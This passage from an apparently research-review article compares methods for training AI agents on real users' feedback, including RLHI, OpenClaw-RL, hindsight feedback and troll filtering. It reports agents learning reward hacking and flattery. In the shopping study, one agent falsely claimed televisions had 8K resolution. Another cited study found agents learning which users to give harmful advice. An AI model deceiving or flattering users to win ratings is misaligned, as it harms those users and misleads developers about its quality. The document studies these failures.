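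#### Rewriting replies that users complained about

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* presents Meta's method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), in two versions. In the first, the model rewrites a reply using the user's follow-up and is trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. The second works even when the user does not follow up. A language model summarises the user's past conversations in a short profile, the agent writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model uses the profile to pick the best and worst replies for training.

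The data came from WildChat, where about 27% of users' messages gave feedback on the previous reply and asked for another attempt. The researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones from Llama 3.1 8B, the model they were training. Some complaints may therefore refer to faults that the new replies don't have.

OpenAI's o3 model compared the trained agents' replies with ChatGPT's original ones in later conversations from 100 users.

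| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites made with the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| Reward model without user profiles | 47.9% |
| Reward model with user profiles | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting alone, which raised the score by 13.8 points. Using the feedback added another 5.7 points.

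Ten people who had not written the original requests also judged 50 replies each. They preferred the two RLHI versions to the untrained Llama model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, which confirms that the training helped. They did not compare RLHI with the versions that ignored users' feedback, so their judgements do not show whether the feedback was the reason.

RLHI also relies on a conventional reward model to filter out poor rewrites. The gain on conversations from real users was 23.4 points when training used this filter and 2.5 points when it did not. The filter can remove a harmful correction only if the reward model gives the resulting rewrite a low score, so a reward model that favours agreeable answers will let flattery through.

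In the therapy experiments by Williams and colleagues, notes about each user let the agent learn which users to give harmful advice. RLHI's profiles could have the same effect, for example by recording that someone likes reassurance. The RLHI paper did not test for this.

#### Combining scores with hints

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both a score and a correction from the same user message. OpenClaw is an AI agent that carries out tasks on a person's own computer. After each user message, a judge model scores the agent's previous step as good, bad or neutral. If the message contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also condenses it into a hint. The system then compares the agent's word probabilities with and without the hint, much as in self-distillation. Almost every turn produces a score, while hints are rarer but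 more informative.

A poor hint can change the agent's word probabilities drastically and make training unstable. So the system generates several hints, uses the one that keeps most of the agent's top word choices in place, and limits how much any one word's probability can change. In a test with a larger agent, choosing hints at random increased the number of sessions needed from about 12.5 to 16.1.

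All the users were simulated by a Qwen model, which played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher using the agent for school mathematics homework. The researchers counted a preference as learned when the agent's first reply satisfied it in three consecutive sessions. When one agent served all three users, training on both scores and hints took about 10.3 sessions on average to learn a preference. Training on scores alone took 14.1 sessions, and training on hints alone took 29.7. Mem0, which stores notes about users instead of retraining the agent, took 14.5. When each user had a separate agent, the combined training had almost no advantage over Mem0, taking 15.0 sessions compared with 15.1.

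The preferences in this test show that a correction can express a doubtful goal. The student wanted homework that did not look AI-written, the teaching assistant wanted feedback at least 100 tokens long, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" The researchers measured only whether the agent met these wishes, so an agent could score well by padding its feedback or congratulating a pupil on wrong answers.

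#### Credit for each stretch of a conversation

A single reward at the end of a long task gives every step the same credit, even a mistake that the agent later repaired. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, keep the final reward, which depends on a verified result such as the correct change to a customer's booking. They add credit for each stretch of work between two user messages, based on how the user reacts:

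- **+1** if the user confirms something, supplies information the agent requested or ends the conversation.
- **−1** if the user asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes the goal.
- **0** if the reaction is vague.

The system compares each stretch with the same stretch in other attempts at the task, then adds the result to the final reward at half weight. This is useful when all the attempts succeed or all fail, because the final reward then does not favor one attempt over another. This happened in 39% of cases for the smaller of the two trained models and 31% for the larger.

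Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on conversations with simulated airline and retail customers, adding credit to the final reward. The baseline used the same training but only the final reward. Across nine customer-service tests, the added credit raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for the smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the larger.

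Nearly all of the larger model's gain came from the two tests on telecom support. On the other seven tests, its average rose by only 0.4 points, and the smaller model's by 2.7. The researchers' explanation is that telecom customers try each step on their own phones and report whether it worked, so their reactions contain information about whether the agent succeeded. An airline customer can't see whether the agent has changed the right record.

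They also tested what happens when the reactions are wrong, using one training run of the smaller model for each condition.

| Reactions used for the added credit | Average success |
|---|---|
| Correct reactions | 39.4% |
| None | 34.7% |
| Reactions moved by one turn | 33.9% |
| Random reactions | 32.7% |
| Reversed reactions | 15.1% |

Both the meaning and the timing of the reactions matter, and systematically misleading reactions do far more damage than random ones. The correct reactions were unusually clean because the simulator privately labeled each message it wrote. A developer would have to infer these labels from real users' words, and Liu and colleagues found that a model often misses such feedback.

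Zhao and colleagues limited the weight on reactions to 0.5 so that the verified result would usually matter more. They note that this reduces the risk of reward hacking but does not remove it. Personal advice has no verified result, so nothing would outweigh the reaction of a user who happily accepts a bad suggestion. The researchers leave tests with real users to future work.

### Waiting for the consequences

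Making better use of the user's next message does not help if the user cannot yet know how the advice turned out. *RLHS* tests a remedy called hindsight feedback, in which evaluators see the consequences of a decision before they judge the agent's help.

The main test was a simulated shop with three products. The agent could see all their features, but the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase did not meet a stated requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,250 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,000 scored 0.8.

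A large Llama model simulated the customers and the results of their purchases. It then compared pairs of conversations, and the researchers used its preferences to train smaller Llama models. The large model judged the agent immediately after the conversation in one condition, and in the other only after receiving information on whether the product met the requirement.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction in one experiment rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' average score fell to −0.71. At least 71% of them must therefore have bought something unsuitable. One agent told a customer that two of three televisions had the 8K resolution they needed, when none did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was lower at 0.41, but the average score rose to +0.18.

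The method works because the agent's claims about a product do not affect how the product performs in the simulation. A false claim about a television's feature may persuade the customer to buy it, but the evaluator then sees that the television lacks the feature. Even a mediocre simulator can help, as the average score was still +0.12 when the agent's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes.

#### A test with 200 people

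The researchers then recruited 200 people, half to use each kind of trained agent. Each participant received a shopping requirement, chose questions from a menu and read replies that the agent had written in advance. Participants rated the service, learned whether any product they had bought was suitable, and rated the service again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
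|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two agents received almost identical immediate ratings, so a developer who compared them in an A/B test of thumbs-up ratings could easily have concluded that they were equally good.

This is the strongest evidence from human participants for any of these remedies, although the purchases were imaginary and a model had supplied all the feedback used in training. Shopping is also a favourable case for simulation, because a product list is enough to establish whether a television has 8K resolution. No such list exists for the results of leaving a job or confronting a friend. The researchers acknowledge that more complex situations would need simulations that adapt to the person and the circumstances.

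Their theory indicates how far ahead the evaluator must look. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the evaluator sees N further steps, the consequences left out can change the comparison between two agents by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ).

When γ is 0.9, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The evaluator has to wait longer for users who discount the future less.

Hindsight feedback also relies on the preferences a person has later, so it could reward an agent for changing those preferences, as in the earlier example of daily companionship.

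### Finding hostile users

Some users give false feedback on purpose. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied this problem for Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, before the company retrained BlenderBot 3 on its users' conversations. They called cooperative users "helpers" and hostile users "trolls".

In the researchers' main test, a classifier had to learn from users' labels whether messages were safe or unsafe. It had only 200 training messages, about ten per user, and half of the users were simulated trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. To find the trolls, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. They then removed individual labels that disagreed with the model, all data from users who disagreed too often, or both.

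| Method | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with subtle trolls |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all troll data, using the known answers | 8% | 5% |

Removing both worked well against ordinary trolls, because a person who mislabels one message tends to mislabel others. It made results worse with the subtle trolls, who submitted only unsafe messages without obvious bad language and labelled them all as safe. No method clearly beat unfiltered training against them. With no trolls, removing both raised the error slightly, from 4% to 5%, because it discarded some honest labels.

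Ju and colleagues also took 527 messages from 81 real BlenderBot conversations and had crowdworkers decide which were poor. A related method that considered each user's other messages found the poor ones more accurately than a method that judged each message alone. The researchers did not test whether an agent trained on the remaining messages would improve. They also did not study repeated rounds of training, in which errors might accumulate or correct themselves.

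Filtering relies on the majority being right. If most users reward flattery, a user who consistently marks it down will disagree with the model and look like a troll, and removing that user's ratings would make the flattery worse.

### Updating the reward model

Even honest and well-informed feedback becomes less useful as the agent's replies change. For example, *MetaRM* (2024) found that as training progressed, a reward model's scores for two replies to the same prompt moved closer together, until the model could no longer tell good replies from bad ones.

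Labelling more old replies may not solve this problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model trained on replies from an earlier policy can remain wrong for the new policy even with unlimited data. A model that can't represent people's judgements exactly must make some errors, and training on old replies keeps those errors small only for similar replies.

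*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says the usual solution is to have people label new replies at intervals, but warns that errors can still accumulate and become hard to correct once the agent stops producing varied replies. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) proposes training the agent, retraining the reward model on the agent's outputs, and then training the agent again.

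In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) present DIAL, a method that adapts the reward model using labelled old replies and unlabelled new ones. One part of the reward model learns to score the old replies. Another part, the critic, learns to distinguish old replies from new ones, while the underlying language model learns to represent the two sets so similarly that the critic fails. If this succeeds, the rule for scoring old replies should also work for new ones.

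Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL during reinforcement learning on 227 prompts that a model should either answer or refuse. A question about how to kill a Python process, for example, sounds violent but is harmless. They trained a small Gemma model as the agent for 20 rounds and adapted the reward model to the agent's latest replies after each round. A larger Llama model checked whether the agent had answered or refused correctly. Over three runs, the agent learned faster with DIAL and did better on prompts it had not seen in training. The results are presented only as graphs, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

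The paper also reports four other tests, in which the difference between old and new data was fixed. When a reward model trained on English judged answers in Korean, Thai and Chinese, DIAL raised its average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%. With only ten labelled safety examples, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. When the model moved from short fragments of student essays to whole essays, its rank correlation with human marks rose only from 0.51 to 0.56, while a model trained on labelled essays reached 0.86.

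DIAL can match old and new replies in the wrong way. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a model that learns to find the one vegetable in a list of fruit, then has to find the one fruit in a list of vegetables. The model could make the two sets look alike and still follow the rule of choosing whatever isn't fruit. A perfect match would also give the new replies the same spread of scores as the old ones, even if training had made most of the new replies better or worse.

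Updating Meta's reward model would not have removed the reward for misplaced farewells, because the updated model would still predict heart reactions from users.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Kind of test | Main result | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation from follow-ups | Ratings do not show what was wrong | Recorded chats, standard tests and simulated users | AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 for Qwen3-8B | Learns requests for flattery as readily as useful corrections |
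| RLHI | Ratings do not show what was wrong | Recorded chats, a model judge and ten people | Preferred to ChatGPT's replies 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% | Depends on a conventional reward model, and profiles could help the agent target users |
| OpenClaw-RL | Scores and corrections each leave out information | Simulated users | Learned preferences in 10.3 sessions, compared with 14.1 for scores alone | Does not check whether a preference is worth satisfying |
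| Credit from the next user turn | One final reward covers a whole conversation | Simulated customers | Success rose by 5.9 and 10.2 points | Needs a verifiable result and informative reactions |
| Hindsight feedback | Users rate advice before they see its effects | Simulated training, then 200 people | Regret rate of 23%, compared with 64% | Needs consequences that someone can simulate or observe |
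| Filtering hostile users | Some feedback is deliberately false | Simulated trolls and 527 real messages | Error fell from 31% to 12% | Misses subtle trolls and may remove honest dissenters |
| DIAL | The reward model falls behind the agent | 227 prompts and a model judge | Faster learning, shown only in graphs | Still predicts the same proxy |
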